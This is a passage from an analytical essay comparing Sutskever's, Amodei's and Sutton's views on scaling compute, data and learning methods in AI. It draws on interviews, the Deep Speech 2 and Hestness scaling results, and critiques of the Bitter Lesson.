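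He went further in the 2025 interview, dividing the recent history of AI into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025. He described pretraining as one recipe for combining compute and data in a network of a certain size. Companies loved it because it was a low-risk investment. They knew that scaling up the recipe would give a better model, whereas researchers paid to find new ideas might come up with nothing. But he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

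He thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and he and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. He suspected that laboratories make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests they want models to score well on. As an example of the result, he described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. That example has dated quickly, given how much programming Anthropic's engineers were handing over to models within months of the interview. His comparison of how much practice people and models need is a stronger argument, and improvements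 in coding tools do not refute it.

Sutskever raised evolution as a possible explanation for the difference. He thought it could account for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, yet people learn them quickly and reliably too. He concluded that people probably have a better method of learning, as McCarthy might have concluded from Amodei's figures on words and synapses. This doesn't quite follow, because evolution may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find that method, and a laboratory might need as much. Sutskever mentioned another possible difficulty, that human neurons may do more computation than people think.

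Sutskever still had faith in neural networks. When Patel gave a reason why a model might struggle to judge, halfway through a long problem, whether it was on the right track, Sutskever said this sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said it might be difficult, but there was nothing deep learning could not do. So he still thought that a network will learn what its training rewards. He complained that the current recipe rewards the wrong things, or gets too little out of each example.

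His view of hardware and ideas did change. In 2017 he had expected the right algorithms to follow once researchers had enough computing power. In 2025 he told Patel that researchers now had a great deal of compute and that there were "more companies than ideas", because scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room". He also pointed out that the best ideas of the earlier period had needed little hardware. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at increasing scale. Sutskever agreed, which is consistent with much of his older view that big experiments settle whether an idea works.

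He also said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". After the interview, he clarified on X that scaling them would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The clarification makes his position harder to test, because better benchmark scores, or even a very useful model, would be compatible with it. The evidence against it would be a model from the existing recipe that learns an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a person does.

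### What he said and did in 2026

Sutskever talked about compute again on 11 May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge asked how more computing power had helped the company, and he described the effect as "the difference between an ant and a cat", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He said OpenAI had needed a lot of money to build a computer as big as the human brain. He had an interest in that answer, because he was defending the decision to set up a for-profit company in which he held about $7 billion of shares. But the answer agrees with what he wrote to Musk in 2017, long before the shares were worth anything like that.

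In July the chip maker Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in SSI. 余 (2026) reported in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that the deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of machines, and should increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever publicly explained that SSI had research worth scaling and that a large Nvidia computer would allow it to do so. Eight months earlier, he had told Patel that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas without the largest machines.

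The two statements fit together if he now thinks he has found a better recipe. He would then be scaling it up, as OpenAI did with pretraining, and the age of research would have been short, at least for his own company. Outsiders can't yet judge whether the recipe is good. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI, which had raised $7 billion by then, might be about to show its first product.

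## Amodei's memo on the "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei's team at Baidu published its results before he turned them into a general hypothesis. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin. Amodei is listed first only because the authors are in alphabetical order. Most recognisers at the time were chains of separately designed parts, such as a model of sounds and a model of pronunciation. The Baidu team replaced most of the chain with one network that converted recordings directly into letters or Chinese characters. They had 11,940 hours of transcribed English speech. A training run would have taken three to six weeks on one GPU, so they used 8 or 16 GPUs and finished in three to five days.

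To see what the data contributed, they trained a 68-million-parameter network on random samples of the English speech and counted its mistakes on recordings that were not used in training.

| Hours of training speech | Errors per 100 words, ordinary recordings | Errors per 100 words, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2 | 51.0 |
| 1,200 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 2,400 | 11.7 | 20.4 |
| 6,000 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
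| 12,000 | 8.5 | 13.6 |

The team called this a power law in which ten times the data removes about 40 per cent of the errors. Going from 1,200 to 12,000 hours removed about that share, but going from 120 to 1,200 hours removed 53 per cent. The returns were already shrinking, perhaps because the network stayed the same size while the data grew. In one series, enlarging the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the errors from 10.6 to 7.8 per 100 words, and from 21.4 to 14.2 on noisy recordings.

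The network's design also mattered. Its first layer originally detected patterns over time only. Replacing it with three layers that detected patterns across both time and pitch cut errors on noisy speech by 24 per cent, with about the same number of parameters. In the other series, going from 38 million to 100 million parameters cut these errors by 17 per cent. The team valued fast hardware partly because it let them try more designs, and Sutskever made the same argument to Musk in 2017.

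Amodei remembers the work mainly for the effect of scale, and he told Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". This understates how precise the paper's measurements were, although they covered only speech. He decided that language was the best place to scale up when he saw the first GPT-1 results, which he dates to 2017. Trillions of words were available, and language models were then small enough to train on one to eight GPUs, so there was much room to scale up both the data and the models.

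### An unpublished document

No copy of the memo appears to be public. In August 2023 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he had not released it and probably should "for historical reasons", though he doubted it would tell anyone anything new. He had shown it to only a few people, partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his early work on the atomic bomb secret. Outsiders therefore know about the memo from Amodei's own account, which he gave at least five years after writing it, when he knew how well GPT-3 and its successors had worked.

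In the 2023 interview, Amodei said he had written the memo around the time of the transformer paper, which came out in June 2017, a year before GPT-1. This adds to the doubt about the memo's date, because he later recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it. He may have been thinking of the results he saw inside OpenAI before the release.

Whether Amodei wrote the memo in mid-2017 or June 2018 affects how original it was, because two related analyses appeared between those dates. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported Baidu's measurements of scaling in four fields that December, and OpenAI released an analysis of the growth in training compute in May 2018.

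It is also unclear how sure he was when he wrote the memo. He told Fridman that he became convinced between 2014 and 2017. In an interview with a16z, a venture-capital firm, he said it was GPT-2 in 2019 that gave him confidence. In 2026 he told Patel that even in 2019 he had put the odds at about 50 per cent, far higher than he thought anyone else would have. These accounts are compatible if he wrote the memo on a strong hunch, but they make it less likely that he saw the matter as settled at the time.

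The two lists of seven ingredients differ too.

| Ingredient | As he gave it in August 2023 | As he gave it in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Listed | Listed |
| Number of parameters | Listed | Not listed |
| Quantity of data | Listed | Listed |
| Quality of data | Listed | Listed, with the need for a broad distribution |
| Length of training | Not listed | Listed |
| Objective | Listed | Listed, and it must be able to scale |
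| Symmetries in the design | Listed | Not listed |
| Numerical conditioning | Listed | Listed, with normalisation; these fill the last two places |

In 2023 Amodei had forgotten the seventh item. He also said there could as easily have been five or nine, since he only wanted to give a sense of what mattered. The omission of "symmetries" is the most important difference, because that item covered the network's architecture. Without it, the hypothesis sounds more like a claim about compute alone.

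### What fails without each ingredient

Training compute grows with both the size of the model and the length of training, so a laboratory short of compute must train a smaller model or stop sooner. Hestness and colleagues found that models that are too small stop improving after a limited amount of data. A version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Stopping too soon wastes a large model because it has not yet learned the patterns that take many steps to learn.

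A model trained on too little data can learn almost nothing. Image classifiers that Hestness and colleagues trained to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object did little better than guessing until they had roughly 25 pictures of each kind. Amodei compares scaling to a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of the reagents runs out.

The quality and breadth of data are harder to measure than the amount. The Baidu team had already suspected that more varied speakers, microphones and background noise might matter as much as more hours of recordings, but they lacked the labels to test this. Amodei's main example comes from OpenAI. He told Patel in 2026 that GPT-1 had trained on about a billion words of a narrow kind of literary text, which he thought was fan fiction. When the researchers tested their models on other kinds of writing, they found that getting better at predicting the fiction did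 not make a model much better at predicting the rest. For GPT-2, they collected web pages that people had linked to on the forum Reddit, and the model began to generalise, as it did with the list of house prices.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI changed the model's size as well as its training data. Big Technology describes GPT-2 as effectively the same model as GPT-1, but ten times bigger. Separating the two effects would require training models of the same size on fiction and on web text, then comparing them on the same tests. Amodei did not describe such an experiment.

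In 2023 Amodei also gave a more favourable account of GPT-1, saying it had convinced him that language was "halfway to everywhere" because, with a little extra training, the same model could translate or solve logic problems. The two accounts are consistent if he was distinguishing GPT-1, which needed extra training for each new task, from GPT-2, which could do some tasks without it. He now compares reinforcement learning to the move to web text, and expects training on a broad range of tasks to bring generalisation in the same way.

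Amodei says an objective can scale if it keeps rewarding a model for learning more. Transcribing speech stops doing this once a model gets every word right. Predicting text gives a model much more to learn. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to know some arithmetic. In another of his examples, Mary puts an object in a room and leaves, and Chuck takes it away without her seeing. To predict what Mary thinks when she returns, a model has to distinguish what she believes from what is true. He said that if the objective doesn't reward the right thing, "you won't get anything", however much compute you use.

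Poor numerical conditioning can make scaling seem to have stopped working. The Baidu researchers compared networks of different depths, all with 38 million parameters, with and without batch normalisation, a method that keeps the numbers passing between layers at a steady average and spread. Without it, networks with seven and nine layers both made 10.8 errors per 100 words, so extra depth seemed to have stopped helping. With it, the same increase in depth cut errors from 9.8 to 9.5. Amodei told Fridman that models had sometimes seemed to stop improving because of numerical problems, then improved again once researchers found the cause.

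The symmetries in the 2023 list are regularities that a network should not have to learn from scratch. A cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of a picture, so convolutional networks such as AlexNet search for the same patterns everywhere. Recurrent networks, including the LSTMs that many researchers used for language before the transformer, apply the same rule at each step in a sequence. But they have to store everything from earlier steps in a memory of fixed size, and Amodei thought this kept them from using information from the distant past. Without the right structure, he said, "the compute doesn't flow". A transformer can access earlier words directly.

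### What others had measured by mid-2018

Hestness and colleagues tested much of this more carefully than the memo could have. Several of them had worked on Deep Speech 2. They divided each dataset into samples, starting at about a thousandth of the whole and roughly doubling each time. For every sample they searched for the model size that made the best predictions on a fixed set of unseen examples. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. They then fitted the formula

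ε(m) = α m^β

where ε is the error, m the number of training examples, α a constant and β the exponent. The more negative β is, the faster the error falls.

| Task | β | Reduction from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, error rate | −0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition, character errors | −0.299 | 50% |
| Translation, error rate | −0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting text by character, loss | −0.094 | 19% |
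| Predicting text by word, loss | −0.066 | 14% |

Theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, so all these tasks improved more slowly than expected, and text improved the slowest. If the curves continued, halving the character errors in speech would take about ten times as much data, and halving the loss on words would take about 36,000 times as much. Loss and error rates are different measures, so this comparison is rough. Still, the exponents alone were no reason to pick language as the best field for scaling. Amodei picked it because the supply of text was large enough to make up for the slow curve.

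The best model size also grew more slowly than the data. For predicting words, it grew about fivefold when the data grew tenfold. Changes to the design usually lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent for text, as did two different speech recognisers for speech. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a laboratory could predict the gains from more data and compute, while better architectures often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

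That fits Amodei's view that clever techniques matter little, but his remarks about architecture fit it less well. He told Patel in 2023 that the slope of the scaling curve would be different with an LSTM or another recurrent network. If so, a network's design affects how much each increase in scale improves performance, and the advantage of a better design grows with scale. Hestness and colleagues did not test transformers, so their results can't show whether he is right. They also thought a method that steepened the curve for language would be immensely valuable.

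Amodei's public statement from this period was more cautious than his later accounts of the memo. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), he and his colleague Danny Hernandez estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems. Where possible, they counted the operations in the network and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise they multiplied the speed of the chips by the training time, assuming the chips ran at about a third of full speed. The two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, and 0.30 and 0.25 for Deep Speech 2. GPT-3 later took more than 12,000 times as much computation as Deep Speech 2.

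They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in 2017. They first gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), compared with 18 months for Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. OpenAI later corrected these figures to 3.4 months and two years. Most of the growth came from researchers using more chips at once and from companies' willingness to pay for them.

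The post named algorithms, data and compute as three causes of progress in AI. Amodei and Hernandez studied compute because it was "unusually quantifiable", and they noted that using huge amounts of it sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. They measured how fast compute was growing but did not estimate how much of the progress was due to it.

*AI and Compute* suggested that the growth in training compute might continue for several more years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied within two months that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. He was right that the pace would not last. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3, two and a half years later, used only about twice as much, whereas the trend would have implied an increase of several hundredfold.

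OpenAI later extended the count back to 1959 and found that the compute behind learning systems had roughly followed Moore's law until 2012. A footnote recommends Moravec's history of the field, even though Moravec believed that typical AI programs had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. OpenAI and Moravec may have been measuring different things. OpenAI counted the total computation in selected training runs, and a slow machine can do a lot of computation if it runs for long enough.

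### Whether the list is still about compute

Patel objected in 2023 that the memo was presumably about LSTMs, and that scaling those up would not have produced Claude 2. Perhaps, he suggested, crediting "scaling" obscured the transformer's contribution. Amodei answered that the transformer belonged on the list because it removed something that had kept compute from having its effect. He agreed with Patel that such inventions remove artificial obstacles rather than add power of their own, and linked this to Sutskever's remark that models want to learn.

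This answer makes the hypothesis as hard to disprove as Sutskever's slogan, because almost any successful technique can count as the removal of an obstacle. The Baidu results also make it hard to credit techniques and compute separately, because the improvement depended on both. Batch normalisation cut the errors of the nine-layer network by 12 per cent but raised those of the shallowest network from 13.6 to 14.4 per 100 words. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses the general case of techniques that do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Researchers who test such a technique on a small model will underrate it, and those who leave it out of a large one may conclude that scaling has stopped working.

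The breadth of the data and the choice of objective are harder to reduce to compute, because they require human work that more chips do not remove. Someone has to collect the web pages. Amodei accepted that reinforcement learning slows a laboratory down because people have to design the rewards, whereas next-word prediction is "there for you". A version of the hypothesis survives these objections: people can meet the other conditions with fairly simple and general methods, and compute then limits how far a model gets. This is still a strong claim, and it would be wrong if progress kept depending on new techniques that were hard to find and specific to one kind of task.

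The list also doesn't specify how much of each ingredient to use. After GPT-3 in 2020, Amodei thought the model had largely captured the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding as much reinforcement learning as there had been pretraining would be more efficient than making the model larger. Both options were consistent with the memo, so it gave him little help in choosing between them. He told Patel that pretraining had gone much further than he expected.

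## Sutton's Bitter Lesson and Sutton's objection to language models

Amodei wrote his memo before Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton recalled writing versions of the essay and giving talks on the idea at least a year before it was published. If Amodei wrote the memo in June 2018, Sutton may have put the idea into words first. Neither man names the other as an influence. Sutton said he was reacting to his long experience of symbolic AI, in which researchers wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand.

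### The argument of the 2019 essay

Sutton's argument began with the falling price of computation. He wrote that most researchers had designed their programs as if their computers would never get faster. In that case, almost the only way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But much more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and a method that can use it then outperforms methods that rely on that knowledge.

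Suppose built-in knowledge lets a program match a rival while using a tenth of the computation, but the program gains nothing from a faster machine. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, the rival catches up in five years on the same budget, without any new ideas.

Researchers could in principle use human knowledge and extra computation together, but Sutton thought the two usually compete in practice. Working on one leaves less time for the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. He gave four examples.

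| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's special structure | Deep search on special hardware, which beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding of the game, to reduce the need for search | Search on a large scale, with learning from self-play |
| Speech | Words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, then deep learning |
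| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep networks that use only convolution and certain invariances |

Sutton wrote that the chess researchers whose methods lost "were not good losers". They said that brute force might have won this time, but that it was not a general strategy or the way people played. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In self-play, a program learns how promising each position is from the results of games against itself, so more computation gives it more games to learn from.

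Sutton described a pattern in this history. Researchers build knowledge into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying. Later their progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who take the opposite approach and scale up search and learning, the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation. With more computation, a program can search further ahead or train for longer.

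Sutton argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. He wanted agents that can discover things as people do, without having people's existing discoveries built in.

By contrast, Amodei's 2023 list of ingredients included symmetries, which he thought a good network should have. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Sutton noted without complaint that modern vision networks build in convolution, which is a symmetry. But he gave no rule for telling acceptable structure from harmful structure.

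The essay gives no formula or date and does not mention language models, but many readers took it to claim that scaling them would be enough. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, describes how the belief that "Scale Is All You Need" spread after the essay, whether Sutton or his readers were to blame. Sutton rejected that reading in the Sequoia Capital interview. "You need fancy algorithms", he said, as long as they scale with computation and do not depend on more human input. He thinks the most important ones are still missing.

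### How well four cases support the lesson

Six days after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), which argued that the successful systems needed as much human ingenuity as before and that researchers had only moved it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. If a network had to learn this as well, he expected training to need many orders of magnitude more computation. He also described a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. No person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network could not reliably work out an object's colour from the pixels. Developers could correct this by collecting and labelling more pictures, but Brooks called that "sleight of hand", since choosing and labelling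 the pictures also builds in knowledge.

The best answer to Brooks is that some human work is much easier to reuse. A hand-written rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs, while a network design such as the transformer works for both text and images. Later results in vision also favoured Sutton. In 2021, for example, a simpler system beat the Oxford researcher's. Pretraining on text also avoids the labelling, although reinforcement learning brings back some of the human work. Brooks was right that comparisons of methods should count all of this work, even if counting it doesn't change which method performs best.

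Brooks also challenged Sutton's explanation for the lesson, which was the falling price of computation. Some chip designers were reporting that the time for a single chip to double in computing power was stretching from one year to twenty. If falling prices drive the lesson, it should weaken as prices fall more slowly. But the computation used in deep learning's training runs was already growing faster than prices were falling, as OpenAI's 2018 count showed. Sutton's prediction held up better than his explanation because companies were willing to pay for more chips. Brooks had noticed the spending too, and complained that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks.

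Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, counted Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and knowledge. It relied on massive search, but it judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook behind its own pawn about half the credit for controlling the open line ahead if the pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Other features came from experts' analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone. Nielsen guessed that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997, though he admitted that he had no evidence for this.

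That makes the word "ultimately" in Sutton's main claim a problem, because it could mean five years or a hundred. A reasonable defence is that Sutton was advising people choosing research programmes, which can last for decades. However, it is hard to think of a result that would count against a claim with no time limit. A critic in 1995 could have cited neural networks as a general method that had failed, and a believer could have answered that they would succeed later.

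Nielsen also gave examples where built-in knowledge works better. Nobody uses deep learning to write an operating system, and progress in factoring large numbers has come far more from better mathematics than from faster chips. Sutton can accept the factoring example, since a faster algorithm is the sort of "fancy" method that makes better use of computation. The physics example is harder for him to accept. Nielsen quoted the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some problems in the theory of subatomic particles are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the right symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems the best amendment anyone has made to the essay, because a network wastes most of its computation if it has to learn from examples a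 symmetry that a physicist can state exactly, while no one can write down exactly what a cat looks like.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a different limit in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He argued that Sutton's examples were all closed-ended, like games and object classification, while common sense is open-ended. Language models have since made this objection much weaker. Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him too. He said that people in the early days of AI called search and learning "weak methods" and systems full of human knowledge "strong" ones, and that the weak methods had now won completely.

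The essay's argument from past cases has two more faults. Sutton chose the cases himself and left out projects that failed despite using general methods and plenty of computation. The four cases are also less independent than they look. Chess and Go are both board games with fixed rules and nothing hidden from the players, and the recent gains in speech and vision both came from deep networks trained on GPUs. The history does support the claim that general methods tend to win when the relevant knowledge is hard to write down and computation keeps growing. Sutton claims less for the lesson than many of his admirers do. When Patel asked whether it would still hold after general intelligence arrived, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history".

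The Bitter Lesson also does not settle how broad a system should be. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but still argues for specialised systems, because a program can concentrate on one field without having anyone's theory of that field built in.

### Learning from what happens

Sutton wants AI to learn from experience, an approach he and his former student David Silver set out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). He told Patel that an agent's experience is a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and that intelligence consists of changing the actions to increase the rewards. The agent's knowledge is also about this stream, such as what will follow a given action, so it can test that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens.

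Sutton's agent has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that identifies the agent's situation, and a world model that predicts the consequences of actions. Sutton stressed that the agent can learn this model from everything it senses, not only from rewards.

Rewards may come years after the actions that earned them. To deal with this, Sutton relies on temporal-difference learning, a method he invented. In its simplest form, the agent changes its estimates by the rule

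V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the total reward it expects from situation s, r is any reward it gets on the way to the next situation s′, and α is the size of the step. Take a chess program that gives itself a 50 per cent chance of winning, captures a piece, and now estimates 70 per cent. There is no reward yet, so the bracket equals 0.2. With α at 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position from 0.50 to 0.52. The same increase of 0.2 also makes it more likely to choose that capture in future. Nobody had to tell it the right move, and it did not have to wait for the end of the game.

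In pretraining, a language model learns from what a person wrote next. Sutton objects that this teaches it to predict what people would say, when it needs to predict what will happen. He also said that such a model has no goal. He likes McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he does not count predicting the next token as a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so the model cannot find out during a conversation whether what it said was right.

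Sutton overstates the difference here. The text on the internet includes replies to questions, results of experiments and error messages from programs, and a model has to learn something about how the world responds in order to predict them. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that a system makes a real prediction only if it corrects the prediction when it turns out wrong, which a language model in use doesn't do. That answer is better than his original claim, but it is about whether a model keeps learning, not whether it can learn about the world from text.

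The objection about goals is now much weaker, partly because Sutton conceded some of it. He agreed with Patel that models which solve mathematics problems in some way have the goal of finding a proof. He thought mathematics was a special case, though, because a system can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

In a June 2026 talk reported by The Decoder, Sutton described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He said ordinary generative AI produces variations but cannot evaluate them. He conceded, however, that systems that add a test, such as a proof checker or a program that either runs or fails, are "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples included Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is built on a language model.

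The largest discovery of this kind came five months later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Claude and Alpöge, a mathematician, proved the hypothesis and how the volunteer communities behind the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. The result is consistent with what Sutton said in June, since mathematics has an exact test for success. It would be very hard to reconcile with the view that language models are a dead end, Patel's summary of Sutton's position in the title of their 2025 interview.

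### Learning that never stops

Sutton's most durable objection is that language models stop learning when people start using them. He bases it on what he and Khurram Javed, another of his former students, call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents, so no training can prepare a system for everything. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and no one could have put those details into a dataset beforehand.

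Javed explained to Sequoia Capital why it is hard to keep adjusting a model's parameters while people use it. Updating a whole network on a single new example damages what the network already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The makers of the programming tool Cursor avoid this by collecting data from many users and making one large update, but this method cannot teach one person's copy something that only that person needs.

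Sutton considers the problem "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own step size and have the network learn those sizes, so that most parameters hardly move when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random starting values, because an ordinary network is randomized only at the start and gradually loses that variety. He and his colleagues published a method of this kind, continual backprop, in *Nature*. They have not yet shown that the whole combination works in a large system, which he hopes to do in the next couple of years. Javed doubts that anyone could add it to an existing language model, because the network has to start learning how to learn when its training begins.

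In July 2026 the two men left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Silver had already left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to Kahn's *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* (2026). Sutton's announcement showed that he disagrees sharply with anyone who thinks existing methods need only more compute. He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, as quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

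At a conference in Shanghai that month, Sutton presented the design he named the company after, in which an agent sets itself smaller problems and builds up abstract concepts by solving them. He admitted that no one can build it yet and said general intelligence might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away (胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). He told journalists there that the previous eight years had disappointed him because the industry had turned to human data after AlphaGo and AlphaZero showed how much a system could learn from simulated experience (金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He was more hopeful about the new interest in agents.

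Many laboratories hope to get past the limits of internet text by training on synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake", because any simulated world will be tiny compared with the real one. Javed added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good. When the interviewer from Sequoia Capital objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and repair the simulators. Sutton's side is now using Brooks's 2019 argument, that the human work has only moved somewhere else, against language models.

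### Amodei's reply

In February 2026 Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, asked Amodei why models that could really learn as people do would need custom-built practice environments.

Amodei said the question combined several separate issues. The practice environments did not worry him because Anthropic uses them, like varied text in pretraining, to help models generalise rather than to cover every skill.

He agreed that there was "a genuine puzzle" in how much more data models need than people do. He guessed, as he had in 2023, that this probably does not matter, and offered a new explanation. The human brain starts with regions that evolution has already connected to particular inputs, while a language model starts with random numbers. Pretraining therefore has to provide some of what evolution gave people, and he placed both pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and the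 learning of a human lifetime.

A trained model can also learn from its context, the text it is given while it works. Amodei placed this between long-term and short-term human learning. A model can take in a million tokens at once, which he compared to days or weeks of a person's reading. He thought that broad training and learning in context might be enough for his "country of geniuses", and would certainly be enough to earn trillions of dollars. Anthropic was also working on a single model that keeps learning on the job, and he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two. One approach is to make the context longer, which he regarded as an engineering problem.

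The comparison with evolution helps explain why a newly created network needs so much data. Sutskever had pointed out three months earlier that people also quickly learn recent skills such as programming, which the comparison does not explain.

His claim that the gap does not matter is convincing where examples are plentiful. If a laboratory can collect trillions of tokens once and then sell copies of the result, it makes little difference that a child would have needed fewer. The claim is less convincing when the examples exist in only one workplace. Patel said his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. A language model does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, he said, but he cannot help it improve as he would a person.

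Amodei answered with the example of programming, where few people complain that a model has not worked at the company for a year. The model reads the existing code into its context and within minutes has the information a new engineer might take six months to learn. Patel replied that code is an unusually complete written record and that most jobs have no comparable record. This seems right, and context length is also a limit. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so at the same rate a model would need a context of about 20 million tokens, even if everything a person learns at work could be put into words.

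Patel's paraphrase of Sutton to Amodei was mostly about efficiency, whereas Sutton had talked more about goals and continual learning. Amodei answered the point about goals indirectly, since reinforcement learning gives a model a goal to reach. On continual learning, he and Sutton agree that current models lack something people have, but they disagree about how much it matters and whether a longer context could replace it. Sutton thinks the important part of learning is forming new concepts, which happens when a model's parameters change, and a longer context leaves the parameters fixed. If Anthropic solves the problem within Amodei's one or two years by letting a language model's parameters change in use, Sutton will have been right about what current models lacked but wrong to reject language models as a starting point.

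Amodei did not address Sutton's historical reason for not starting with language models. Patel had suggested to Sutton that language models could provide a foundation and experience could build on it. Sutton agreed that this was not a bad plan in principle. But he said that in every earlier case people could have started with human knowledge and then added scalable methods, and that in practice this had always turned out badly. He said he was only speculating about the cause, but he thought people get locked into the approach they know.

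### Whether language models follow the lesson

Sutton thinks language models both follow the Bitter Lesson and depart from it. They follow it in using a general method that can take advantage of enormous amounts of computation, and they overtook symbolic approaches in language, where those approaches had lasted longest. But they depend on what people have written. Sutton expects them to run short of this text and then lose to systems that get their data from experience, which would make them another case of researchers relying on human knowledge for too long.

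The best precedent for that prediction is AlphaGo, which began with human knowledge of Go and later lost to AlphaZero, which began without it. But AlphaZero was given the exact rules of its games and could play as many games as it needed. An agent in an office or a hospital has no such rules and must learn from experience what its actions will do. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said the field had no examples yet of systems that learn a model of the world and then plan with it. Javed narrowed this claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

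Language models follow the lesson as Sutton stated it in his 2019 essay. He warned researchers against building in their own theories of how the mind works, and internet text is not such a theory. He also counted deep learning for speech among the lesson's successes, and those systems learned from huge training sets, such as Baidu's transcribed recordings. Since he accepted systems trained on human transcripts, it is hard to see why training on human text should disqualify language models.

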